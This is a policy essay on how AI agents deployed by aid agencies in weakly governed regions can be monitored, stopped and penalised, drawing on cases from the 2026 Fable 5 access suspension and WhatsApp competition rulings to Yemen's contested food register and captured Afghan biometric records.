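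Funders can easily undermine these rules. Ruppert and colleagues found that agencies were reluctant to share complaints because they feared losing money if the funder saw them. A funder that treats many complaints as a sign of failure will probably receive fewer of them, whether or not the agent improves. The funder would do better to ask how quickly the agency corrected its mistakes.

Monitors could also test the channel by phoning or visiting households that the agent removed. One UN agency has its partners collect phone numbers from at least 30% of aid recipients, then calls them to check that the aid arrived. In the district, monitors could take a random sample of the removals and ask each wrongly removed family whether they had noticed, complained, reached anyone and got their food back. The answers would replace the invented halves with real percentages and show at which of the four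 steps the most people dropped out.

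## Stopping and penalising agents without a strong state

Suppose the complaints channel works and shows that the agent in the district wrongly removed 30 families from the food register. The aid agency restores them but leaves the agent running as before, because having staff approve every edit would be expensive. Someone needs to stop the agent or penalise the agency for keeping it running. Proposals such as the EU's rely on the threat of a penalty, but the ministry cannot collect a fine.

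Other organisations could act instead. The provider could close the agency's account, and the messaging platform could remove the agent from its service. A company that supplies internet access, hosting or payments could cut the agency off. The funder could suspend its payments, or a foreign government or court could intervene.

### What a threat is worth

A simple way to compare these threats is to work out what each would cost a deployer on average:

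expected loss = chance of detection × chance of enforcement × size of the loss

Suppose the law sets a fine of $100,000, the ministry has a 10% chance of detecting misconduct, and it collects 20% of the fines it imposes. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $2,000. Losing an account with a provider might cost the deployer $30,000, mostly in disrupted work and new software. If the provider closes the account in 80% of detected cases, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $2,400. These figures are invented, but they show how a smaller penalty can be the stronger threat if it is more likely to be imposed. The ministry would have to collect 24% of its fines to match the provider.

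Better detection strengthens both penalties. If monitors, auditors and complaints raise the chance of detection to 20%, the expected penalty is $4,000 from the fine and $4,800 from the account closure. An overseer can therefore usefully invest in detection before anyone has settled who will impose the penalty. Better enforcement helps only the organisation that improves it, and the ministry has far more room to improve. At 10% detection, the expected penalty from account closure would rise to only $3,000 if the provider always closed the account, while the expected penalty from the fine would rise to $10,000 if the ministry collected every fine.

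To work, a threat must also outweigh what the deployer gains by ignoring it. If the agency saves $4,000 by leaving the agent's edits unchecked, neither threat is enough on its own at 10% detection, but together they carry an expected loss of $4,400.

Penalising careful deployers by mistake weakens the threat. If the provider also closed the accounts of 2% of careful deployers, a careful deployer would lose $600 on average. Misconduct would then cost only $1,800 more than good conduct, a smaller difference than the fine creates if the ministry never punishes a careful deployer.

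This calculation assumes that someone at the agency weighs costs and benefits. An agency that doesn't know its agent misreads messages cannot decide to fix the problem, but a credible threat might persuade it to test the agent. In Olken's experiment, Indonesian villages lost less money when they knew an audit was certain, which suggests that detection can matter even when formal punishment is rare.

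### The five levers in the district

The table gives likely answers for the district. Some are inferences, and the cases below are the evidence for the rest.

| Lever | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Who bears the cost | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider closes the account | The provider's staff, under its own terms | Messages to the model and its replies | Within hours of a decision | The agency, and families who use any of its agents | The agency, if the provider's terms allow it |
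| Messaging platform removes the agent | The platform's staff, under its own terms | Activity on the agency's account, and complaints | Within hours for one account; months for a change of terms | Every family that reaches the agency through the app | The agency; in some countries, a competition authority can intervene |
| Internet, hosting or payment company cuts service | The company, sometimes under pressure from a government | Location, traffic or transactions | Within hours of a decision | Everyone who shares the service | The customer; a regulator can help only where it licenses the company |
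| Funder suspends money | The funder's officials | The agency's reports, audits and monitors' findings | Often not before the next instalment | Families, unless the funder protects the food budget | The agency, by negotiation |
| Foreign government or court acts | Officials or judges in another country | Possibly secret for a government; open to challenge in court | Hours for a government order, years for a lawsuit | Possibly every user of a model; in a lawsuit, the losing side | Anyone with standing and money for lawyers in that country |

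The families bear some of the cost in most rows and have no reliable appeal in any of them.

### Closing an account

Providers can look for misuse because customers' requests pass through their servers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes monitoring intended to catch people who get around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of its most powerful models at the time. The company also required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so it could study such attempts.

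Monitoring of this kind looks for activities such as hacking. It would probably not flag a polite exchange about a change of address, even if the agent then made the wrong edit, so someone else would have to tell the provider about the fault, and there might be little time to do it. The woman's family disappeared from the distribution list three weeks after the edit. If the agent ran on Fable and Anthropic deleted the messages after 30 days, she would have about nine days from then to reach somebody who could ask the company to keep them.

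Acting on a decision takes much less time. At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It was already past midnight in East Africa, so an aid agency there with an agent running on Fable 5 would have started Saturday without that agent.

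### An order from the provider's home government

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department's letter contained no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

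Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled. Export rules allow the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. But it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to *The Wrong Lever* by the newsletter writer adakonig.

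A provider's home government can therefore switch off a hosted model around the world, even when the provider objects, and it will do so for its own reasons, in this case cyberattacks. The ministry in the district could not have obtained such an order against the faulty agent, and it would have had no say in an order that stopped an agent that worked well.

Deployers outside the US still have little way to predict the next withdrawal of a model. The US administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, criticised its willingness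 to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" (Axios, 2026, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*).

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a deployer that had prepared to switch could have moved its agent to one of them. The deployer would still have had to repeat its tests, because a different model might misread different messages.

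### WhatsApp and the states that could bargain

Messaging platforms can also remove many agents at once by changing their terms. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, which organisations use to connect their software to the app. The new terms excluded general-purpose AI assistants that competed with Meta AI and were due to take full effect on 15 January 2026.

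The agency's agent could probably have stayed, because the policy still let organisations use chatbots to serve their own customers (TechCrunch, *Brazil orders Meta to suspend policy banning third-party AI chatbots from WhatsApp*). The dispute was about competition, and nobody accused the excluded assistants of harming users, but it is still a useful test of what a government needs to make a platform reverse its decision.

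Italy acted first. On 24 December, the Italian Competition Authority announced that Meta must suspend the terms while an investigation continued (*A576*, 2025). Meta then told AI companies they could keep serving people in Italy.

The dispute lasted longer in Brazil, where the competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the policy in January 2026. A federal judge paused the order, but according to CADE, a later ruling lifted the pause because it might do more harm to competition and consumers than the order itself. Meta then let the chatbots back in but began charging for their messages. In April, CADE's tribunal decided that the charges broke its order and upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais until Meta fully complied. Meta argued that the order had never prohibited charges.

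Meta responded similarly in the EU. In March 2026 it replaced its ban with a fee, which the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats as equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June, 237 days after Meta introduced the policy, the Commission gave it five working days to restore free access. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta said it would appeal and called the decision regulatory overreach, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

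These authorities had competition laws they could use immediately, staff to investigate, and markets that Meta would not want to lose. WhatsApp has more than 150 million users in Brazil (PPC Land, *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move*, 2026). Meta still contested the orders, and in Brazil and the EU it found a new way to disadvantage competitors. An authority that could issue only one order and had nobody to check what happened next might have accepted the fee as compliance.

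A country can bargain with a platform even if its state is weak in some regions. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria* reports that the country's competition and consumer authority imposed a $220 million penalty on Meta in July 2024 for alleged abuse of market power and privacy violations. Nigeria's government struggles to enforce rules in parts of the north-east, but the authority in the capital can investigate a foreign company, and the country is a large market. The investigation took three years, which is too slow for a family that needs its rations restored.

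Smaller countries may need to act together. In February 2026 the competition commission of COMESA, a trading bloc that includes the Democratic Republic of Congo, Libya and Sudan, opened an investigation into the WhatsApp terms (Digital Policy Alert, *COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission investigation into Meta Platforms over alleged abuse*, 2026). A Ugandan advocacy group had complained. The investigation was still open when the EU issued its order in June (Natoolo, *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta as EU Orders WhatsApp to Reopen*).

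An older case more closely resembles the district's situation. According to Techsoma Africa, South Africa's Competition Commission found in 2022 that Meta had broken competition law by blocking GovChat, a government messaging service, from WhatsApp's business interface. A platform's decision can cut people off from public officials, but South Africa had an authority that could challenge it.

### Satellite internet in Myanmar

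Companies that supply internet access usually know less about an agent than a provider does, and their sanctions affect more people. In October 2025 SpaceX cut off more than 2,500 terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, compounds where workers defraud foreigners online with false romances and business offers. The shutdown followed press reports about the centres, according to Arab News' *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025). Myanmar's military had also announced seizing 30 terminals in a raid on one compound, KK Park.

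The case did not involve AI agents, but a similar shutdown would stop any agent that relied on the connection. It could be quite precise, because SpaceX can disable individual terminals by their identification numbers. But in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*, Starlink vice president Lauren Dreyer said only that the terminals were "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". A terminal's location is weak evidence of who uses it, since a clinic and a criminal gang could be on the same street.

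It is hard to know how many innocent people lost their connections. Human Rights Myanmar, which campaigns on the issue, says reports of widespread Starlink outages that month suggest the response may already have harmed civilians, though outages can have other causes. The group also says the military wants the company to withdraw completely, and so encourages people to assume that scammers use all of the country's Starlink terminals. Frontier Myanmar's *Starlink troopers* describes fears that the shutdowns might affect resistance groups as well as civilians. A company that relied on the military's information might therefore punish the military's opponents.

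Starlink has no licence to operate in Myanmar, so the government cannot penalise it by withdrawing one. Users who are disconnected by mistake are unlikely to complain to a state that forbids the service.

Some American officials thought SpaceX had done too little. In October, a US congressional committee began investigating Starlink's role in scams. In November, the Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals at several compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable them. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes the company's response as minimal. Warrants for specific terminals at least require someone to identify a target, so they protect neighbours better than a shutdown based on location.

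Cutting the district's internet connection would be a poor way to correct a food register, because the agent could keep editing it from a server in another country. Hosting and payment companies can target the agent more precisely if they can isolate it. For example, a payment company could refuse the agent's instructions to close accounts while continuing to pay families.

### Suspending money

The funder can withhold support that the agency needs, but families depend on that support too. When USAID suspended food aid to Ethiopia because of theft, it also stopped food for people who had still been receiving it. The agency knows that a humane funder will hesitate to do this over a faulty agent.

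A smaller threat may therefore work better. Suppose the district's grant is worth $2 million, including $60,000 for the agent. With a 10% chance of detection and a 1% chance that the funder would then suspend the whole grant, the expected penalty is $2,000. If the funder would instead withhold only the agent's budget in 80% of detected cases, the expected penalty is $4,800. The funder could then use the withheld $60,000 to pay staff to answer families' messages while the agency repairs the agent.

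This works only if the grant separates the cost of the agent from the cost of food. The agreement should also specify which findings allow the funder to withhold money and who reviews disputed decisions. Without such rules, a new government in the funder's country could cut the programme for unrelated reasons and use the agent as an excuse.

### The Kenyan case against Meta

A lawsuit gives the people harmed a say in what happens to the company, but it is slow. In December 2022, Ethiopians Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan research organisation, filed a petition against Meta in Nairobi. They accuse Facebook of promoting harmful content during the war in northern Ethiopia. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

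In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to dismiss the case. It argued that the dispute was about a contract, since users had agreed to bring their claims in American courts. It also argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad and that it had no employees in Kenya, only a contractor whose work had ended in 2023.

In April 2025 the judge, L. N. Mugambi, refused to dismiss the petition. The petitioners said that Facebook content moderators working in Kenya had contributed to the harm. The judge held that the court could examine what the moderators did or failed to do, even where the effects reached beyond Kenya. The case then went to the chief justice to appoint at least three judges to hear it. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reports that Meta asked for permission to appeal.

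The ruling did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong, and establishing that the case could continue took nearly 28 months. But it shows that people from one country can sometimes sue a company based on another continent in a neighbouring country's courts.

The moderators' location was crucial. A court might find it much harder to act against an AI provider with no staff or contractors in the region. The agency and its local suppliers would be easier to sue, though the fault might lie in a model that neither controls. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

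### Open-weight models

When a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the provider has no account to close. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Supreme Court rulings have also left the US government little room to regulate these models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

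This also weakens a provider's threats against customers who use its hosted models. If the agency could replace a closed account with an open-weight model for $5,000, losing the account would cost it $5,000 instead of $30,000, and its expected loss would fall from $2,400 to $400. Harsh penalties could also leave customers less supervised, because an agency that switched would no longer send its conversations through the provider's servers, and the chance of detecting its next fault might fall.

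However, an agent also needs access to other systems. To remove a family from the register, it needs a password or other permission to edit it. Whoever runs the register can withdraw that permission without knowing which model the agent uses. The messaging platform can still close the agency's account, and the funder can still withhold money. An overseer facing an open-weight agent should therefore start with the systems that the overseer can change.

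A deployer with its own model, computers, records and money can ignore most of these companies. It may still need an internet connection, but cutting that could also harm its neighbours, as the Myanmar case shows.

### Whether companies should have this power

The best argument for letting companies enforce rules is that they can act where no state can. A provider can stop an agent in the district without sending anyone through a checkpoint or getting the agency's cooperation. If the provider waited for a legitimate authority, the agent would keep removing families. Companies already choose whom they serve, so it seems better for them to consider harm when they do.

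The objection is that this lets companies write the terms, decide what counts as a breach and impose penalties in services they do not understand. They often keep the evidence to themselves. They answer to shareholders and their home government, while the families can neither vote them out nor switch to another provider.

The WhatsApp dispute partly supports this objection. Meta said that AI chatbots strained its systems, but the Italian authority found that they accounted for less than 1% of message traffic and that Meta had not answered OpenAI's offer to help cover its costs (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, 2025, *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots*). The Commission also rejected the technical argument in its full decision (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta's own assistant stayed on WhatsApp throughout. Technical reasons for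 removing an agent may therefore conceal a commercial interest, and an outsider would need access to the company's data to find out.

Anthropic accepts in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An aid agency could reasonably ask a provider for the same kind of process before losing its account.

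The case for company enforcement is strongest when a company stops an action that is causing serious harm and could cause more before anyone else can respond. It is much weaker when the company is punishing a deployer, because there is time to hear the deployer's side first. A company can suspend an agent's dangerous permission on fairly thin evidence if it restores the permission after a quick review. Closing an account permanently should require stronger evidence, written reasons, and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

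### Graduated steps

In the district, the agency, its funder and its suppliers could agree in advance on a series of increasingly severe steps. The steps below are inferred from these cases, and nobody has tested them together on an AI agent. Before any shutdown, staff must be able to take over the agent's work.

That fallback can be fairly small. If families send 400 messages a day and each takes ten minutes, answering them all would take about nine people working seven and a half hours each. But if only one message in ten could affect someone's food, one person could handle those 40 while the rest wait or receive a standard reply. The agency should switch the agent off for a day every few months to check that staff have the passwords, a recent copy of the register and a way to receive urgent messages.

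1. **Warn the agency and set a deadline.** Whoever finds the fault sends the evidence, and the agency must restore the affected families and explain the cause before the next food distribution.
2. **Remove the dangerous permission.** The agent can still answer questions and propose edits, but a member of staff must approve any change that could stop someone's food. The agency can do this itself, or the company that runs the register can do it under its contract.
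3. **Pause the agent and use the fallback.** This is appropriate if the agent also gives dangerous answers or nobody can find the cause of the fault. Families should receive a message in their own language that tells them how to reach a person.
4. **Withhold the agent's budget.** The funder leaves the money for food alone and pays for the fallback with what it withholds.
5. **Close the account.** The provider or messaging platform gives notice, lets the agency copy its records and hears an appeal. The notice period should be long enough to move the remaining services.
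6. **Cut off hosting or internet access.** Companies should do this only if the earlier steps have failed, the harm is severe, and they can identify the particular server or device.

An emergency can justify acting before sending a warning. If the agent is removing households every hour, the company that runs the register should immediately withdraw the agent's permission to edit it and send the warning afterwards. The company would need the right contact at the agency, because if the notice sits in a general inbox over a weekend, families could have no one answering their messages.

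If the first steps are gentle, a deployer may do nothing until a warning arrives. To discourage this, the agreement could punish concealment more severely than error. An agency that reports a fault and restores the families would face no penalty, while one that hides the fault or alters its logs would skip the gentler steps and lose the agent's budget. Honest reports would also raise the chance of detection, which makes every other threat in the list a stronger deterrent.

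The agreement should state how the agency can start using the agent again. In the case of the faulty register, the agent might have to handle the auditor's test messages about absent relatives correctly and work for a month with staff approving every removal. If it passes, the funder releases the money. If it fails, the staff who took over can keep doing the job, and families can still write to them.

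## Dealing with armed groups that hold territory or run agents

The agency, its funder and its suppliers could agree on every step from a warning to a shutdown without consulting the armed group that runs the checkpoints, but the agency would still need the group's permission to work. Suppose a commander hears that families have been losing their food because of a messaging app. He might send a man to the agency's office to order it to switch the AI agent off, or to ask for a password so that the group can check the agent's work itself. A year later the group might be running its own agent, perhaps to search lists of travellers for people it wants to arrest.

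Each of these cases calls for a different response. When a group permits or blocks an agent, the agency has to negotiate or leave. When a group asks to supervise an agent, it is offering to do necessary work, though possibly for its own ends. When a group runs its own AI, it has no licence or grant that could be withdrawn. Proposals such as the EU's assume that people accept the overseer and that the overseer is not itself a source of the harm. Armed groups are often a source of the harm, and outside agencies can fail to be accepted, as the WFP did in Yemen.

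### The dispute over Yemen's food register

The Houthis, an armed movement, seized Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and govern the north, while the internationally recognised government controls areas in the south. On 31 December 2018, the World Food Programme announced that many people on its lists in Sana'a had not been getting their food. It had investigated after food aid appeared in the city's markets. Its monitors photographed trucks illicitly taking food from distribution centres. They also found that local officials were manipulating the choice of recipients and that distribution records were false. At least one local partner, affiliated with the Houthi-run education ministry, had committed fraud.

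The WFP wanted more monitoring, a new way of choosing recipients, and biometric registration by fingerprint, iris or face. It had been discussing biometrics with the Houthis since December 2017, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*. The Houthis objected that Yemeni law did not allow the WFP to control the data.

In June 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) suspended general food aid in Sana'a city, which affected 850,000 people. It kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers (WFP, *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*). According to its planning papers from that year, the WFP would consider a wider suspension if the Houthis rejected biometrics. Its head, David Beasley, had told the Security Council that people on the ground were breaking agreements that Houthi leaders had signed (UN News, *UN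 food agency begins ‘last resort’ partial withdrawal of aid*).

The Houthis accepted a new registration process in August 2019, and food distribution resumed after a break of about two months (UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019)). The WFP planned to register 9 million people in Houthi areas (Arab News' *UN resumes Sanaa aid distribution halted after Houthi thefts*). But the system was still not running there in February 2020. A Houthi official again called the WFP's demand to control the data illegal, and said the Houthis had proposed other ways of ensuring aid arrived (Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*).

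Under the compromise that followed, registration devices would stay off the internet and the WFP would keep the data in a joint server room inside Yemen, according to Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid*. Clausen and Martins (2021) reported in *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* that by July 2021 the WFP had registered more than 1.6 million people in the government-held south, while the north was still slow to accept the system.

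An independent evaluation published by the WFP (2025) found that nobody had updated the food lists since 2018. Families who had recently fled the front lines often got one emergency ration and no further help. In December 2023 the WFP paused general food distribution across the north because it was short of money and had not reached an agreement with the Houthis, after nearly a year of talks, to cut the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. Twenty-two aid organisations warned in a statement published by the International Rescue Committee (2023) that restarting would take at least four months even with an agreement.

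The two sides reached a general agreement later that month. In April 2024 they began a pilot in three districts, where families registered with national identity documents and the WFP applied ten criteria for including a household and nine for excluding one. Food distribution resumed in the pilot areas in mid-2024. The WFP planned to extend the process to 70 districts, but later events prevented it.

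On 31 May 2024 the Houthis began a series of raids in which they detained 13 UN staff and at least 50 people from Yemeni and international organisations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Yemen*. In 2025 they detained more people, forced their way into UN offices and seized property, the World Food Programme said. The agency suspended its work in the north that August and in January 2026 began ending its staff's contracts there (Hallam (2026), in *Yemen*). The decision left 365 people without jobs, and a UN official blamed it on insecurity and a lack of money (Arab News' *UN food agency shutting down in Houthi-held northern Yemen*).

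The Houthis say the detained staff are spies, and the UN denies it. The Houthis' acting foreign minister told Reuters that 43 local UN staff would face trial on suspicion of links to an Israeli strike that killed senior Houthi leaders in August 2025, and that prosecutors had supervised every step (The Jerusalem Post). In August 2026 the Houthis sent at least six detainees for prosecution, including a UN employee and a UN consultant (Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026)). By November the Houthis were believed to hold more than 100 people, and a second UN staff member had died in their custody, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026).

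The fingerprinting project began as a check on food theft, but within months it had turned into an argument about who may keep a list of the population. It was only partly to blame for the trouble, since the war, the Israeli strikes and the collapse in funding would have strained relations anyway.

### The case for each side

The WFP had good reason to want a better register. It had good evidence of theft, many Yemenis have no identity documents, and officials can forge or take paper ones. Biometrics had also worked in Uganda, where re-registering refugees restored confidence in a programme that had faced allegations of fake registrations, as NextBillion's *Viewpoint* notes.

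The Houthis argued that the WFP was not neutral and might be a front for intelligence work. Clausen and Martins think the WFP's partnership with Palantir, an American data analysis company, gave this suspicion some credence. The WFP had said Palantir would not receive recipients' personal data. Many recognised governments would also refuse to let a foreign body hold their population's fingerprints, so the legal objection was not absurd, but it also suited the Houthis. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group told Devex that they had diverted food to their own fighters or sold it, and that both sides in the war had misused aid.

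Neither side could obtain free consent from recipients. Registration was formally voluntary, but PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that published Clausen's policy brief on the dispute, notes that critics doubt whether consent means much when a family needs to register to eat.

Biometrics would also have fixed only part of what the WFP found in 2018. Fingerprint checks can confirm that the person collecting a ration is the person on the list, but they can't confirm that an official listed that person honestly or stop anyone from diverting food from the warehouse.

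Whether the suspension was worth it depends partly on how much food was reaching people before it. Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development told Devex that if nothing reaches people without a new system, the right thing is to stop the aid, but that the choice is harder if half of it gets through. Assuming half did, 425,000 of the 850,000 people in Sana'a would have been receiving food, and a two-month suspension would have deprived them of 850,000 person-months of food. If new controls then raised the share getting through to 80%, an extra 255,000 people would receive food each month, which would make up the loss in a little over three months. If the share rose only to 55%, it would take 20 months. Eight months after the suspension began, the biometric system had not started in Houthi areas, so any gain by then had to come from other controls.

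According to the evaluation summary that the WFP (2025) gave its executive board, the later, longer pause lacked adequate safeguards for the most vulnerable, and both the pause and the failure to resume distributions also harmed perceptions of the agency's neutrality. An overseer that withholds food as leverage may lose the acceptance that its oversight depends on.

An AI agent would make this kind of dispute harder to settle. The Yemeni compromise kept registration devices offline and the data in the country. A hosted model would send families' messages to a company's servers, usually abroad, which is what the Houthis objected to. Running an open-weight model on a local machine would meet the objection, but the provider could no longer oversee the model, and the armed group could enter the building where the machine was kept.

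### The Taliban's school inspectors

Armed groups sometimes monitor public services better than the state does. Before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they supervised schools in the districts they held that the Afghan government staffed and foreign donors helped pay for, but ran few ordinary schools themselves. Ashley Jackson described the arrangement in *Life Under the Taliban Shadow Government* (2018), which draws on interviews in districts that the Taliban controlled or contested. Taliban monitors visited schools, checked teachers' attendance and influenced what was taught. Many people credited them with reducing absenteeism, which officials in the capital had failed to do.

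This worked because an absent teacher is easy to spot, the monitors lived nearby, and nobody doubted that they could punish. The Taliban had ample power over staff, which residents in the larger Ugandan clinic trial lacked even though they had report cards. However, the evidence comes mostly from interviews, and people living under the Taliban might have been careful about criticising them.

The same inspectors enforced Taliban rules on who could attend school. Human Rights Watch found in *"You Have No Right to Complain"* (2020) that few local Taliban officials let girls stay in school past puberty, and that some allowed no girls' schools. After 2021 the Taliban closed secondary schools to girls across the country.

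This is a hard case for the view that an overseer needs only to be effective and accepted. A boy whose teacher came to class got a real education, whoever made the teacher come, and refusing to work with the inspectors would have left more classes without a teacher. But parents could not accept the attendance checks and reject the limits on their daughters, because one authority imposed both and nobody could remove it. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the acceptance was fear.

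In the district, the commander's men probably know which villages received food last week. The agency should listen to them and compare what they say with families' accounts. Letting them approve or reverse the agent's edits is riskier, because the power to restore a hungry household would also let them remove one they consider hostile. A group's effectiveness and local acceptance are good reasons to use its information, but authority over people's food also requires some normative legitimacy. At a minimum, the group must apply the same rule to everyone, and people must be able to appeal to someone it does not command.

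### Records that fell into other hands

Even an overseer with good intentions can leave dangerous records behind. The United States paid for an electronic personnel and pay system for Afghanistan's army and police. Like the WFP's register, it was an anti-corruption tool, intended partly to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2021 that the system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields. These included biometric details, relatives' names and the names of two elders who had vouched for the recruit. The details used to check that a soldier was real also identified people who could be questioned if he went into hiding.

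When the government fell that month, the Taliban gained control of this and other systems. They also captured handheld devices that American forces had used to scan irises and fingerprints. Human Rights Watch warned in March 2022 that the Taliban might already have used such data against opponents. Nobody has established how many arrests or killings resulted from the databases, and the Taliban could also find people through neighbours and paper files. Other people could obtain such data too. In 2022 German researchers from the Chaos Computer Club bought a used American military scanner on eBay for $68 and found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on its memory card.

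Records can also be passed on through official channels. Ashour (2023) cites biometric data that UNHCR collected from Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar, which then reached Myanmar's government. UNHCR has said that it asked refugees for permission to share the data. Some refugees had feared this would happen. Devex reports that Rohingya in Bangladesh went on hunger strike in 2018 over UNHCR's biometric registration.

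Trusting whoever controls a territory now isn't enough, because control can change quickly. In September 2026 the Houthis seized Yemen's Red Sea coast, and more than 120,000 people fled their homes (Slodkowski 2026, *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate*). A register that looks safe in a government-held town might be under an armed group's control within a week.

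### What a hostile holder could do with each log

Monitors, auditors and people handling complaints need records of what an agent did. Before creating or sharing a record, the agency should ask what someone hostile could do with it. For example, an auditor would read the woman's message about her brother as the cause of a faulty edit, but a commander might suspect that the brother had joined the other side.

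The table applies the question to the district. The answers are inferences from the cases above and from how agents work.

| Record | Why an overseer needs it | What a hostile holder could do | How to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families' messages | To compare the request with the agent's edit | Find absent men, critics and people planning to move | Staff outside the district read them; auditors see copies without names or places |
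| Food register | To check who should be on the list | Find displaced families and sort them by origin | Monitors carry only the households they will visit, with no origin or phone number |
| Log of edits | To find wrongly removed families | Track who moved and when | Code numbers replace names, and the key stays outside the district |
| Complaints | To trace faults and provide a remedy | Punish those who complained | An independent group keeps them and sends the agency mixed lists to recheck |
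| Monitors' names and routes | To confirm that visits took place | Threaten or kidnap monitors | The monitoring firm keeps them and deletes routes after verifying the visits |
| Village totals | To spot unusual removals | See where displaced people are gathering | Publish after a delay, and combine small villages |
| Auditor's test messages | To repeat tests after an update | Learn which wording makes the agent remove a household | Keep them with the auditor |

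Leaving out names does not always conceal people's identities. In a village of 40 households, "a widow with five children who arrived in March" may describe only one family. A total that shows a single removal can also identify someone.

How long an agency keeps messages matters as much as what they contain. At 400 messages a day, an agency that keeps everything for two years holds 292,000 messages. If it deletes them after 90 days, it holds 36,000, so a raid exposes about an eighth as many. Ninety days would still leave time to investigate a case like the woman's, and the agency could store the few disputed conversations elsewhere for longer.

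Deleting records makes it easier to hide a fault, so the auditor needs some assurance that the agency has not altered the log before an audit. Each night the agency could compute a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to an auditor abroad. The auditor learns nothing about the families from the code, but can use it later to check that the log has not changed since that night, though not that it was complete to begin with.

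Encryption helps if nobody in the district holds the key, because a raid on the office would then yield unreadable files. Local staff would still be in danger, because armed men may not believe a clerk who says that only a colleague in another country can open the register. The agency should explain the arrangement to the group before anyone has a reason to doubt it.

An agent can make a register easier for an armed group to search than paper files or an ordinary database. Searching a captured database used to require the software and some idea of how it worked. If an agent can read the whole register, anyone holding a staff member's unlocked phone can ask it in ordinary language which families came from a certain town, or which have a son aged 20, and get an answer. The agency should therefore build a limit into the register that lets the agent read only the record of the family it is talking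 to.

### Armed groups that use AI

The best-known claim about AI on a battlefield with weak state control comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that forces loyal to the recognised government had attacked the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, a year earlier, and that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" them. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries explosives, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

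The panel described what the drones could do, but it did not show that any Kargu-2 had picked its own target in that battle or killed anybody. Many news stories nevertheless reported the first killing by an autonomous robot. The maker's chief executive later said that the drone attacks only on an operator's command. The case is also poor evidence about armed groups because the people who used the drone were on the government's side, though that side relied heavily on militias.

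It is more useful as a lesson in oversight, because it shows that overseers may be able to trace who shipped a weapon even when they cannot establish whether it acted alone. Wreckage and video can identify a drone's model but may not show whether a person was controlling it. To establish that, investigators would need the drone's logs or its crew's testimony. The panel had an easier time tracing the supply line, and concluded that sending the Kargu-2 to Libya had breached the embargo.

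Armed drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in the first four months of 2026, and attacks with them quadrupled in Colombia between 2024 and 2025, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). In Sudan, both the army and its opponents fly drones. These figures are weak evidence of AI use, because a person may have steered the drones throughout. Counting every one as an autonomous weapon would repeat the mistake that people made with Libya.

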